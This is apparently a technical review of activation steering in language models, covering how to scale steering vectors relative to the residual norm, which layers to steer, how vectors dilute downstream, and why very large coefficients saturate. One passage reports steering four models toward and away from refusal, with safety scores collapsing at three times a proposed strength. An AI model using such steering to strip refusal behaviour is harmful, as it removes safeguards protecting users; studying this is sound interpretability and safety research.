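An unsuitable unit can also create an apparent trend across models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested concept steering in 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Each steering direction was the difference between the mean activation on sentences about a concept, such as Paris, and the mean activation on neutral sentences.

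One study first tested steering with a deliberately uncalibrated method, adding the raw difference vector at a fixed layer with the same coefficient in every model and measuring the probability of the target's first token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose steadily with size, as if steerability emerged in larger models. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the residual norm, with no clear relationship to model size. If the vector were perpendicular to the residual stream, a coefficient of 1 would rotate the stream by 7° in one model and 15° in another.

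In the corrected version, Wu and colleagues rescaled each direction to length 1 and stated strength as a fraction of the layer's residual norm. They chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on others. They also changed the outcome measure to the log-probability of the target concept's words minus that of a control concept's words, for example Paris words minus Tokyo words. Steering still worked in all five Qwen3 models. The effect grew by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of model size, but the trend was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

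The correction changed the outcome measure as well as the unit. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues kept the new outcome measure and compared raw and normalized units, each with the layer and strength either fixed or selected. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. Raw units at a fixed setting gave a slope of 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, so the better outcome measure was enough to remove the significant result. Normalized units with selected settings gave a slope of 0.31, no smaller than before, with an interval from −2.87 to 4.05.

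The audit therefore shows that equal raw coefficients did not produce equally strong interventions, but it does not show that normalizing the strength flattened a real trend. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test was underpowered, and estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also mention an earlier study in which steering became less effective in larger models, the opposite pattern, though uncalibrated coefficients could produce either result.

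The models still responded differently when strength was stated as a fraction of the norm. In every model the effect rose with strength, peaked and then fell, but the peak came at different strengths. When Wu and colleagues fixed the strength at one full norm and the layer at two thirds of the model's depth, the share of concepts that passed their tests ranged from 25% to 88% across Qwen3 models. They attribute most of that variation to the choice of layer and a smaller part to the strength.

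### Fractions of the norm that have worked

Two experiments steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 15 and arrived at similar fractions, although they found their directions in different ways.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested 50 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores whether a steered answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The paper kept the best-scoring strength for each concept. For its own method, the median best strength was 0.6 of each token's norm, and 37 of the 50 concepts fell between 0.5 and 0.7. The median was 0.6 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma-2-9B, both at layer 21. The paper did not cross-validate these strengths, so some of the variation between concepts is probably noise.

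The goal of the second experiment was to make the model mention the Eiffel Tower in its answers. The experiment was modeled on Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic steered its Claude model to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. The steering direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The best coefficient was about half the typical residual norm at the steered layer. With a much smaller coefficient, the model answered normally, and with a much larger one, it repeated fragments of words.

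Adding a perpendicular vector with 0.5 to 0.6 of the residual stream's norm turns the stream by 27° to 31°. After normalization, earlier content keeps 86% to 89% of its former size, so the effect is far from saturation. The agreement between the two experiments is encouraging, but both inserted topics into text and judged the results in the same way, so other goals may need other strengths. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the best strength for the ordinary difference of means was 0.7 in Llama, 0.6 in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma.

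The Eiffel Tower experiment used a coefficient expressed as a multiple of the layer number. This unit worked because the norm in Llama 3.1 8B grows by roughly one per layer, so layer 15 has a norm of about 15. The same unit would fail in the 46-layer Gemma model, whose mean norm is already about 940 at layer 0.

Even when strength was stated in a good unit, no single value worked for all prompts. With a coefficient of 8, about 0.53 of the norm, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, while a coefficient of 11, about 0.73, produced gibberish. On a request for business ideas, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Norms in this model vary by only about 10% between ordinary tokens, so dividing by each token's own norm would not remove this difference between prompts.

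### Dividing the norm by √d

The post *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, on the forum LessWrong, proposes a formula that would make most hand-tuning unnecessary:

α = r̄/√d

Here r̄ is the layer's mean residual norm on a small calibration set, and d is the residual stream's dimension. An operator can multiply the result by another factor to try stronger or weaker steering.

Making α a fixed fraction of r̄ keeps the relative strength the same at every layer, and the factor 1/√d sets that strength. The post justifies this factor by the size of the dot product between a stream of norm r and a random unit vector, which is typically about r/√d. The dot product has mean zero and root mean square r/√d.

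Dividing the residual stream's norm by √d gives the typical size of its component along a random direction, but this doesn't establish how large a component the model needs before its behavior changes. Dividing by 50 or 100 instead would keep the relative strength just as uniform across layers. Dividing by √d also implies that a model with four times as many dimensions needs half the relative strength, and the random-direction argument doesn't support this.

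The post reports steering four instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, toward and away from refusal at layers between 40% and 90% of their depth. Another model judged their responses to harmful requests. Without steering, their safety scores were 98.9%, 89.6%, 88.6% and 62.7%, respectively. Steering toward refusal raised all four scores, and at the strength given by the formula, Gemma reached 100% and Qwen 97.3%. Steering away from refusal lowered the scores, and every model collapsed at three times the formula's strength.

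A collapse at the same multiple in four model families is some evidence for scaling the coefficient with the norm. It is little evidence for √d in particular, because the post reports no comparison with another constant. The post also reports no control with random directions of the same length. Such a control would matter because a judge might rate a damaged model's incoherent answers as safe.

The number of steered layers probably explains how such a small strength could work. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a relative strength of 1/64, or 0.016, which turns the stream by 0.9° if the vector is perpendicular to it. The strengths that worked at a single layer were more than 30 times larger. Steering 40% to 90% of a 32-layer model adds vectors at about 16 layers. If those vectors pointed the same way and later layers neither amplified nor removed them, they could total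 at most 16/64 = 0.25 of the residual norm. At three times the formula's strength, the total could reach 0.75, close to the fraction that produced gibberish in the Eiffel Tower experiment. If the vectors were perpendicular to one another, the total at the formula's strength would be only about 0.06. A strength tuned for many layers therefore can't be reused at one layer, whatever its unit.

### What a fraction of the norm leaves out

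The quantity r̄/√d is more naturally interpreted as a measure of variation. If all tokens have norm r, the root mean square of the stream's component, averaged over d perpendicular directions, is r/√d. Adding a vector of length r̄/√d therefore shifts the stream by about one unit of typical variation, assuming the steering direction is typical. An operator can test this assumption by projecting activations from ordinary text onto the direction and measuring their spread.

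Activations at the same layer can vary much more along some directions than others, and a fraction of the norm does not reflect this. Suppose a layer has an average norm of 100, with a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 20 along another. Adding a vector of length 40, or 0.4 of the norm, turns a perpendicular stream of average norm by 22° in both cases, and normalization shrinks the earlier content by the same factor. But the vector moves the stream by 20 standard deviations along the first direction and only 2 along the second. The first state is far outside anything the model normally processes, while the second is unusual but plausible.

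The main limit of norm fractions is that they measure what normalization does to the residual stream, not how far the state has moved from its usual range along the steering direction. Wu and colleagues similarly caution that equal norm fractions don't guarantee an equal functional dose.

In the AxBench results, the best strength depended on the direction, even with the same Llama layer, concepts and method of adding the vector. For the ordinary difference of means, it was 0.1 for 16 of the 50 concepts and 1 for three others. For the paper's own directions, it was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. Some of the 0.1 values may only mean that steering failed at every strength and the weakest did the least damage. Still, a fraction that works for one direction may not work for another at the same layer.

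Natural variation in a feature's activation is not a reliable unit on its own either. Anthropic reported steering Claude with 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum observed activation. In Llama, the Eiffel Tower feature had a maximum of 4.77, so the same rule would have given coefficients of roughly 25 to 50, or 1.6 to 3.2 times the residual norm. But coefficients above about 20 almost always produced gibberish, and the best one was only about twice the maximum. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, since the Claude model is much larger and its architecture is not public.

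A multiple of natural variation also does not show how much normalization will shrink the rest of the stream. If the standard deviation along a direction is 20, steering by eight standard deviations adds a vector of length 160. In a perpendicular stream with a norm of 100, that vector has a relative strength of 1.6, and normalization shrinks the earlier content to 53% of its former size. For a concept that rarely appears in ordinary text, the standard deviation may be so small that even a weak intervention is a huge multiple of it.

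A fraction of the residual norm is the better unit for choosing which strengths to test first at a new layer or in a new model, and the multiple of natural variation then shows whether a direction needs a different range. Readers can convert a published steering result between units if the paper reports the raw coefficient for a direction of length 1, the length of the original difference vector, the median and spread of the residual norm at the steered positions, and the mean and standard deviation of the unsteered stream's component along the direction.

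## Choosing the layer and following the vector downstream

Norm growth weakens a steering vector in two ways. A fixed coefficient has less effect when the vector is inserted at a later layer, because the residual norm there is usually larger. After insertion, the vector is also diluted as later layers add their own outputs to the residual stream.

### The share of a carried vector

A vector αv inserted at one layer is still in the stream at every later one. To a first approximation, its length as a share of the stream at reading layer j is

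share at layer j = α/r_j

where r_j is the residual norm at that layer without steering. The insertion layer does not appear in the formula. The approximation assumes that later sublayers write the same outputs as they would without steering.

The table shows the formula's results for a vector of length 20 in a stream that has norm 100 at layer 5 and grows by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL.

| Insertion layer | Share at layer 5 | Share at layer 17 | Share at layer 29 | Share at layer 41 |
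| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 17 | – | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 29 | – | – | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 41 | – | – | – | 0.04 |

At layer 41, the vector's share of the residual norm is 0.04 whether it was added 36 layers earlier or at layer 41 itself. Treating late insertion and dilution as separate reductions in its strength therefore counts the same norm growth twice.

Inserting early helps because more layers can respond to the vector, and they do so while its share is larger. In this example, a vector has a share of at least 0.1 at 16 layers if inserted at layer 5, at four layers if inserted at layer 17, and at none if inserted at layer 29.

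Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested how long the vector has to stay in the stream. They added a vector at one block and subtracted it at a later one, leaving only the changes that the layers in between had made in response. The effect lasted only when they removed the vector late, at blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. Their main experiments inserted the vectors at blocks 7 and 8, so a few layers of response were not enough. Weaker vectors may behave differently, since these were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations when it performs the task and when it doesn't.

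Comparing layers at equal relative strength changes the trade-off, because a later vector then has a larger share of the residual norm near the output, while an earlier one still has more layers to act through. In the example, holding ρ at 0.2 requires vectors of length 20, 34, 58 and 98 at layers 5, 17, 29 and 41. At layer 41, their shares are 0.04, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.20.

### The effective layer horizon

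A researcher who worked on the 2023 norm measurements asked whether dilution eventually makes old content irrelevant. Suppose the stream has norm 100 at layer 0 and the MLP there writes an output of length 5. After 30 layers of 5% growth, the norm is about 432, and the output's length has fallen from 5% of the norm to 1.2%. The effective layer horizon is the smallest number of preceding layers whose outputs a layer needs for the model to work about as well as it does with all of them. In a model with a short horizon, late layers build mainly on intermediate results and make little direct use of the earliest layers' outputs.

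Another researcher tested the idea by giving each sublayer only the sum of recent outputs and measuring the model's loss at different horizons. GPT-2 Small seemed too small to show an effect. In GPT-2 XL, the loss fell smoothly from nearly 9 at the shortest horizons toward its normal value of 3.14, falling fastest between horizons of 10 and 25. The researchers interpreted this as a roughly exponential decay in the importance of earlier layers.

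The curve is hard to interpret because a horizon affects only the layers after it. With a horizon of 25, about half of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers still receive their full normal input, so the loss would improve even if distance didn't matter. The researchers suggested truncating the stream only from layer 20 onward and testing horizons up to 20, although this would not test the first 20 layers.

Truncation also interferes with normalization. Removing old outputs usually reduces the residual stream's norm, so normalization makes the recent outputs unusually large before they reach the next sublayer. When a researcher deletes a single component, the same rescaling enlarges what remains and so compensates for part of the loss.

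The experiment supports a gradual fading of the steering vector's influence, but not a fixed cutoff. If the residual norm grows 4.5% per layer, dilution reduces the vector's share of it to 64% of the initial value after 10 layers and 33% after 25. A strong steering vector may be much longer than a typical sublayer output, so it could still matter after more layers than an ordinary output does.

### When the approximation fails

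The share formula can fail because later sublayers receive the altered stream and change their outputs. The steered stream at layer j is

h_j + αv + R_j

where h_j is the unsteered stream and R_j is the sum of all the changes in the outputs of the sublayers in between. The share formula is exact for the vector itself, but it describes the whole effect of steering only when R_j is negligible.

Even then, the share doesn't always fall with depth. In the 46-layer Gemma model, the mean norm drops by 14% from layer 42 to layer 43. A vector with a share of 0.1 at layer 42 would have a share of 0.116 at layer 43, assuming the model reduced the norm by cancelling other content and not by rescaling the whole stream.

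Later layers can also counteract the vector. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which produce text by removing noise over many steps, and steered their internal estimate of how far the process had gone. It intervened at layer 6 and tracked the estimate at later layers with probes, small models trained to recover a value from activations. By the final blocks, the probes gave nearly the same values with and without steering, except when the steering target was extreme. *Stories in Space* (2026) found a similar recovery when steering at a single layer with the weights of a linear probe. The effect appeared at that layer but disappeared a few layers later and did not change the model's behavior.

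The angle between the steered and unsteered streams can also grow downstream. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle at the last token grew from about 12° at the steering layer to over 40° at the final layer. If the vector were perpendicular to the stream and later layers didn't respond to it, a doubling of the stream's norm would have cut the angle to about 6°. Turning a stream by 40° takes a change at least 64% as long as the stream, so the later layers must have added a lot to the difference between the two streams.

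The angle can grow without the additional change pointing along v. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and measured how the resulting shift changed from layer to layer. If later layers didn't respond to the vector, every token would carry the same shift, and the cosine between each token's shift and the average shift would stay at 1. For a vector inserted at layer 0 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine was 0.96 at the next layer, 0.42 at layer 15 and 0.31 at layer 25. At 0.31, the part of a token's shift perpendicular to the average is about three times as long as the part along it. Most of the change at that depth therefore came from responses that differed between tokens.

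The cosine rose again to 0.57 at the final layer. Vectors inserted at different layers also produced similar average shifts there, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between any two. The exception was the shift from the vector inserted at the last layer, which had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others.

### Two weak layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B

In the same study, vectors inserted at two layers worked much worse than those at neighboring layers, and Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to a normalization layer. They trained one vector at a time, with the rest of the model frozen, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. Each vector started at zero, so training determined both its direction and its length. The scores below are average accuracies on six math benchmarks. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy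 decoding always takes the most likely token.

| Insertion layer | Accuracy with sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| 26 | 36.9 | 39.6 |

With sampling, every layer from 0 to 22 scored between 35.1 and 40.1, so the drop at layers 23 and 24 stands out. With greedy decoding, that drop was less than half as large.

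To find the cause of the lost accuracy, Sinii and colleagues trained more vectors at each point between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization recovered most of that accuracy. They concluded that this normalization limits the effect of a vector that passes through it.

Dilution is unlikely to explain the poor result at layer 24. Training could lengthen a vector to compensate for a large residual norm, and the vectors at layers 25 and 26 worked well although the norm is probably at least as large there. The input normalization also doesn't remove anything from the residual stream. If the successful layer-25 vector were inserted at layer 24, the residual connection would carry it intact to the end of layer 25, along with any changes it caused in that layer's outputs. So either training failed to find that solution, or layer 25 responded to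 the vector in a way that undid the benefit.

A vector inserted after the normalization avoids division by the RMS and multiplication by the learned gains. It also enters only the attention sublayer, not the residual stream, so it can influence later layers only through the attention output. Sinii and colleagues also show that adding a vector to the values of an attention head (the content that the head copies between positions) adds a fixed vector to the head's output, whatever the attention pattern. Inserting after the normalization is therefore partly equivalent to steering the stream after attention. The improvement could come from that, from the different scale or from changed attention patterns, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

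Other results in the paper also suggest that the problem is narrow. Vectors from layers 0 to 22 pass through the same normalization and work well, perhaps because they have already acted through earlier layers. The shift from the layer-24 vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the vector trained at layer 25, the lowest value for any pair of neighboring layers, so training had found an unusual direction there. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed no comparable drop. The spread Sinii and colleagues report comes from repeating the evaluation, so it doesn't measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

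Two further tests would isolate the role of normalization. The first would keep the vector in the stream but make layer 25's normalization divide by its unsteered RMS. If accuracy recovered, the change in the divisor would be responsible. The second would also keep the vector in the stream but give layer 25's attention sublayer its unsteered input. If accuracy recovered, the sublayer's response to the vector would be the problem. Without these tests, the result shows that a trained vector can perform badly when added before a particular normalization layer, but not that dividing by the norm is the cause.

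### Steering at several layers

An operator who steers several layers has to add up the vectors that are still in the stream. Suppose the same direction goes in at n successive layers, each time at relative strength ρ, and the unsteered norm grows by a factor g per layer. At the last of these layers, the carried vectors together have the share

total share = ρ(1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/gⁿ⁻¹)

because the vector added k layers earlier has shrunk by gᵏ relative to the stream. For ten layers at ρ = 0.1 and g = 1.045, the sum in parentheses is 8.27, so the total share is 0.83. A perpendicular stream turns by 40°, compared with 5.7° for one insertion. To reach a total of 0.5 instead, each layer should get 0.5/8.27, or about 0.06.

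Vectors built separately at each layer usually differ in direction, which reduces the total.

| Cosine between any two of the ten vectors | Total share | Turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.83 | 40° |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 32° |
| 0 | 0.26 | 15° |

The calculation assumes the operator sets each vector's length from the unsteered norm. If the code computes the norm during the steered run, that norm includes the vectors already added, so each added vector makes the next one longer. In the example with identical directions, the total then reaches 0.92. Storing the unsteered norms beforehand avoids this feedback.

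Steering at several layers can help when later layers remove the vector. Suppose each layer cancels 30% of the carried vector while the residual norm grows by 4.5%. The vector's share of the norm is then multiplied by 0.67 per layer, so a single insertion at 0.1 falls to 0.013 after five layers. Ten insertions at 0.1, one per layer, bring the share to about 0.3, where it levels off because each layer reduces it by almost as much as each insertion adds. This could explain why *Stories in Space* found that the effect persisted to the output when steering covered a range of layers. However, steering over a range also added more in total, so a fair comparison would include a single-layer vector as strong as the combined ones.

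### Logging the vector at later layers

An operator can check all of this by running the model on the same tokens with and without steering and comparing the two runs. If each run generated its own text, the residual streams would soon differ because the words differ.

1. Generate a response with or without steering and feed the full text through the model twice, once with the vector and once without it.
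2. At the input of every normalization layer after the insertion point, record the unsteered stream h and the steered stream h′. This includes the normalization before each attention sublayer, the one before each MLP and the final one before the prediction.
3. Calculate the difference Δ = h′ − h, its component along the steering direction, Δ·v, and its total length, ‖Δ‖.
4. Divide Δ·v by ‖h‖ to get the measured share, and compare it with the predicted share α/‖h‖.
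5. Calculate the turn as the angle between h and h′.
6. Report the median at each layer, separately for steered and unsteered positions, and leave out tokens with massive activations.

Most software can do this with hooks, functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model produces or receives activations. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used hooks on the outputs of three layers to add vectors at every generation step. Hooks on layer outputs alone don't capture the state between attention and the MLP, so hooks on the normalization layers are better for logging.

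The next table shows four results the log might contain for a vector of length 20, measured at a layer where the stream has norm 488. The predicted share is 0.041. The turns are calculated assuming that the total change is perpendicular to the stream.

| Change along v | Total change | Turn | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 2.3° | dilution only |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6° | later layers wrote against the vector |
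| 60 | 65 | 7.6° | later layers wrote along the vector |
| 20 | 200 | 22° | later layers responded in other directions |

The angle alone can't distinguish the last two cases, so the growth from 12° to 40° in *One Model, Many Minds* doesn't show which direction the additional change pointed. When vectors are added at several layers, α in the predicted share becomes the component along v of the sum of the vectors added so far. If the model has outlier dimensions, the operator should repeat the calculation after applying the learned gains.

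Unsteered positions also need a separate log. If an operator steers only the prompt, the vector affects the generated tokens only through attention. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) steered a vision-language model this way, adding the vector only to image tokens and not during later generation steps. The edit still affected those steps because the model reuses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. At the generated tokens, the carried vector's share is zero, so any change is the model's response to the steering at earlier tokens.

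### Comparing layers at equal relative strength

A sweep over layers with one raw coefficient varies the effective strength along with the layer. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected vectors of fixed length into a sentence in the prompt and asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it detected an "injected thought". The high detection scores at early layers were an artifact, since the vectors also pushed the model toward "yes" on unrelated factual questions. The scores still show how strongly each injection disturbed the output. The last column below uses the rule of thumb that this model's residual norm roughly equals the layer number.

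| Layer | Adjusted accuracy at α = 5 (chance is 50%) | Approximate ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 70.1% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 59.0% | 0.63 |
| 12 | 53.2% | 0.42 |
| 16 | 51.3% | 0.31 |
| 24 | 49.5% | 0.21 |

The relative strength falls by a factor of six between layers 4 and 24, so the table can't show whether late layers are insensitive or received a weaker intervention.

A second experiment by Hahami and colleagues is more informative. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences, with coefficients up to 20, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. At layer 4, a coefficient of 8 gave 65% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Beyond layer 8, accuracy was at chance for all strengths. By the same rule of thumb, a coefficient of 8 at layer 4 has ρ = 2, and a coefficient of 20 at layer 11 has ρ = 1.8, so strength doesn't explain the difference between those layers. The task requires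 attention to move information from the altered sentence to the end of the prompt, and a vector injected later leaves fewer layers for this.

To compare layers fairly, an operator can set the coefficient at each layer to ρ times the median unsteered norm at the positions to be steered. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass from one language model to the next, used the mean norm instead. It took layer 26 of a 28-layer model as the reference and scaled the coefficient at each other layer ℓ by the ratio of mean norms, r_ℓ/r₂₆. It also recomputed the direction from the activations of each steered layer. The trait appeared most strongly when the model was steered at layer 26.

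Raj got a different result when steering four models at seven depths, with relative strength held at 0.2. The experiment steered one behavior and measured the effect on six others. The average side effect was 0.036 on a probability scale at about 42% of the models' depth and 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. So the layer matters even at equal strength, and the best depth varies with the model and the outcome measured.

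In the main experiments, Raj first scanned all layers with multipliers of 1 and −1. The relative strength of the same multiplier could differ between layers, so the scan could favor layers where the intervention was stronger. The later search covered nine layers and multipliers up to 2, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The selected layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

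A layer may also be unsuitable because the model has not yet represented the concept in a form that a single direction can capture. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a measure of linear accessibility as its main predictor of steering success. For all five core concept families in Gemma-2-2B, the measure was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Increasing the coefficient at layer 10 can't make up for a direction that doesn't represent the concept.

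The same paper measures how sensitive the output is to disturbances at each layer. It adds random vectors with 1% of the residual stream's norm, records the change in the token scores, and divides that change by the length of the added vector. The disturbances have equal relative strength at every layer, but the division turns the result into an effect per activation unit. For example, if the disturbance changes the scores by 0.5 at two layers with norms of 100 and 400, the added vectors have lengths of 1 and 4, so the reported sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.125. Multiplying each sensitivity by the layer's residual norm allows a comparison at equal relative strength and gives 50 for both layers.

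## Finding the largest usable strength

After choosing the layer, the operator has to decide how long the vector should be. Normalization limits how far a vector of any length can move the next-token scores, but a model at that limit no longer responds to its prompt. The usable strengths are well below the limit, and the operator has to search for the largest one.

### Why the effect of a huge vector levels off

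Suppose an operator adds αv at every token position and keeps increasing α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the stream after the last block as

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the stream at the insertion layer before steering and R(α) is everything that the later sublayers write during the steered run. It includes their ordinary outputs as well as the changes that steering causes.

Each later sublayer takes in a normalized vector, whose length before the learned gains is √d however large α becomes. Attention averages vectors computed from such inputs, using weights that sum to one, and the MLP applies a continuous function to its input. Neither can write an output longer than some fixed length. A model has a finite number of sublayers, so R(α) has a maximum length too. The added vector has no maximum. Eventually αv outweighs h + R(α), and the final normalization returns almost what it would return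 for v alone. The scores therefore approach a limit:

y(α) → LN(±v)Wᵀ as α → ±∞

y(α) is the list of scores (logits), one per vocabulary token. LN is the final normalization, including its gains, and W is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final state into scores. The plus sign applies to positive steering and the minus sign to negative. The limit does not depend on the prompt, so every prompt leads to the same next-token probabilities.

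The final stream's direction approaches v as α grows, at a rate that depends on the stream's norm near the output. If the rest of the stream, excluding αv, has norm at most E, the angle between the final stream and v is at most arcsin(E/α) when α > E. For E = 500, this bound is 30° at α = 1,000 and 5.7° at α = 5,000.

The layers just after the insertion saturate at lower strengths than later layers do. In the earlier example, the stream has norm 100 at layer 5 and 488 at layer 41. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 at layer 5 puts the next sublayer's input only 5.7° from v. At layer 41, the stream is 26° from v if the other content has norm 488 and is still perpendicular to v. At this strength, the scores may already have lost most of their dependence on the prompt. When every later sublayer takes in nearly the same input for every prompt, R(α) is also nearly the same, and only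 h still differs. An operator should therefore test whether the output responds to the prompt, without waiting for the scores to reach their limit.

Even when the effect of steering is bounded, it can still make the model's output unusable. If the operator also steers the generated tokens at a very large strength, the model draws every token from one fixed distribution. Greedy decoding then repeats a single token, and sampling produces a string of unrelated words. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered toward joy with a multiplier of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For mathematics, they included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

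As the steering coefficient grows, the prediction error levels off at a high value. The best model that ignores the prompt gives each token its average frequency in the text, and a model that mostly predicts words about joy does worse than that. A flat stretch at the high end of a coefficient sweep can look like robustness when the model has already stopped using the prompt.

### Steering only some positions

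The proof requires a non-zero steering vector at every position. With LayerNorm, the vector's entries must also not all be equal, since subtracting the mean would then reduce it to zero. If only some positions are steered, the limit still holds at those positions, because the argument needs αv only in the residual stream at the position that produces the prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the same pattern in the next-token probabilities when they steered only the last token.

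Steering affects an unsteered position only through attention to earlier, steered positions. As the steering strength α grows, the keys and values at those positions approach fixed limits, so the effect on the unsteered position also levels off. The unsteered position keeps its own content and can still attend to other unsteered tokens, so its prediction can depend on the prompt however large α is.

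Tokens with massive activations are a partial exception, even when the steering vector is added at every position. The first token in LLaMA2-7B has a norm of about 3,044, so adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 turns its residual stream by only 18°. The same addition leaves an ordinary token with norm 19 about 1° from the steering vector. The first token's smaller rotation probably does little to preserve the prompt, because that token's state is nearly the same in every prompt.

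The largest usable strength probably also depends on which token positions are steered. Steering the whole prompt can overwrite information that the answer depends on, whereas steering only the generated tokens leaves the prompt's keys and values unchanged. An operator who changes the steered positions should therefore search for the limit again.

Steering only some of the generated tokens reduces the damage. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compared this with steering every token in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows three measures of text quality from one of the paper's tests. Higher perplexity is worse.

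| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences | Distinct two-word sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 27.2 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 33.5 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 44.1 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 48.6 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

These figures cover only quality, and steering fewer tokens may also weaken the intended behavior. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that replacing one token had a limited effect on the model's internal state at the next step, and concluded that an operator has to repeat the intervention during generation to maintain the effect.

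### How probabilities change before the limit

To describe what happens at moderate strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed a much simpler model, the unconstrained features model, which has no attention, MLPs or normalization. It freely learns a separate vector for each context (the tokens so far) and multiplies that vector by W to get the scores. The vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping groups of tokens, one per concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group. They also assumed that the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly.

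In this model, the effect of steering depends on one number per token, its log-odds M(z). This is the token's average log-probability in contexts that express the concept minus its average log-probability in the contrasting contexts. It is positive for the concept's own tokens and zero or negative for all others. Adding αv multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and the softmax then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

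p_α(z) ∝ p(z)·exp(αM(z))

As α grows, a token's probability changes at a rate of p_α(z) times the difference between its log-odds M(z) and the average of M under the current probabilities. Probability moves toward tokens with high log-odds, so this average keeps rising. A token gains probability while its log-odds are above the average and loses it once they are below. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds gain probability at every α, and only those with the lowest lose it at every α.

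In the invented example below, tokens A and B belong to the concept, and C stands for the rest of the vocabulary. Cross-entropy is the model's average prediction error, in natural-log units.

| α | A (M = 2) | B (M = 1) | C (M = 0) | A and B together | Rise in cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
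| 3 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.11 |

B belongs to the concept, but its probability peaks at α = 2.24 and then falls as A becomes dominant. The concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model, and that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. They infer that steering works best in a range of strengths where the concept's tokens have gained probability but a few of them have not yet crowded out the rest. The peak's position depends on the context, so this range differs between prompts.

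For small α, the theory gives the rise in cross-entropy as

ΔCE ≈ ½·Var(M)·α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. In the example it is 0.126, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.016 at α = 0.5, and the exact value is 0.019. Halving a weak coefficient therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error, and a small step in any direction starts out flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. Strictly, this follows only for a perfectly trained model, since an imperfect one could in principle improve slightly in one direction.

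The simplified model describes the rise in cross-entropy but fails at large strengths because it has no normalization. In the example, it predicts that cross-entropy eventually rises without limit, by almost 1.9 per unit of α, and that token A's probability approaches 1. In a real transformer, normalization makes the scores approach finite values, so cross-entropy levels off and several tokens can keep some probability.

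### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The other nine came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The tests covered twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. Each steering vector was the difference between average activations on 500 texts expressing the concept and 500 contrasting texts. In the main experiments, they added the vector at every prompt position in a middle layer.

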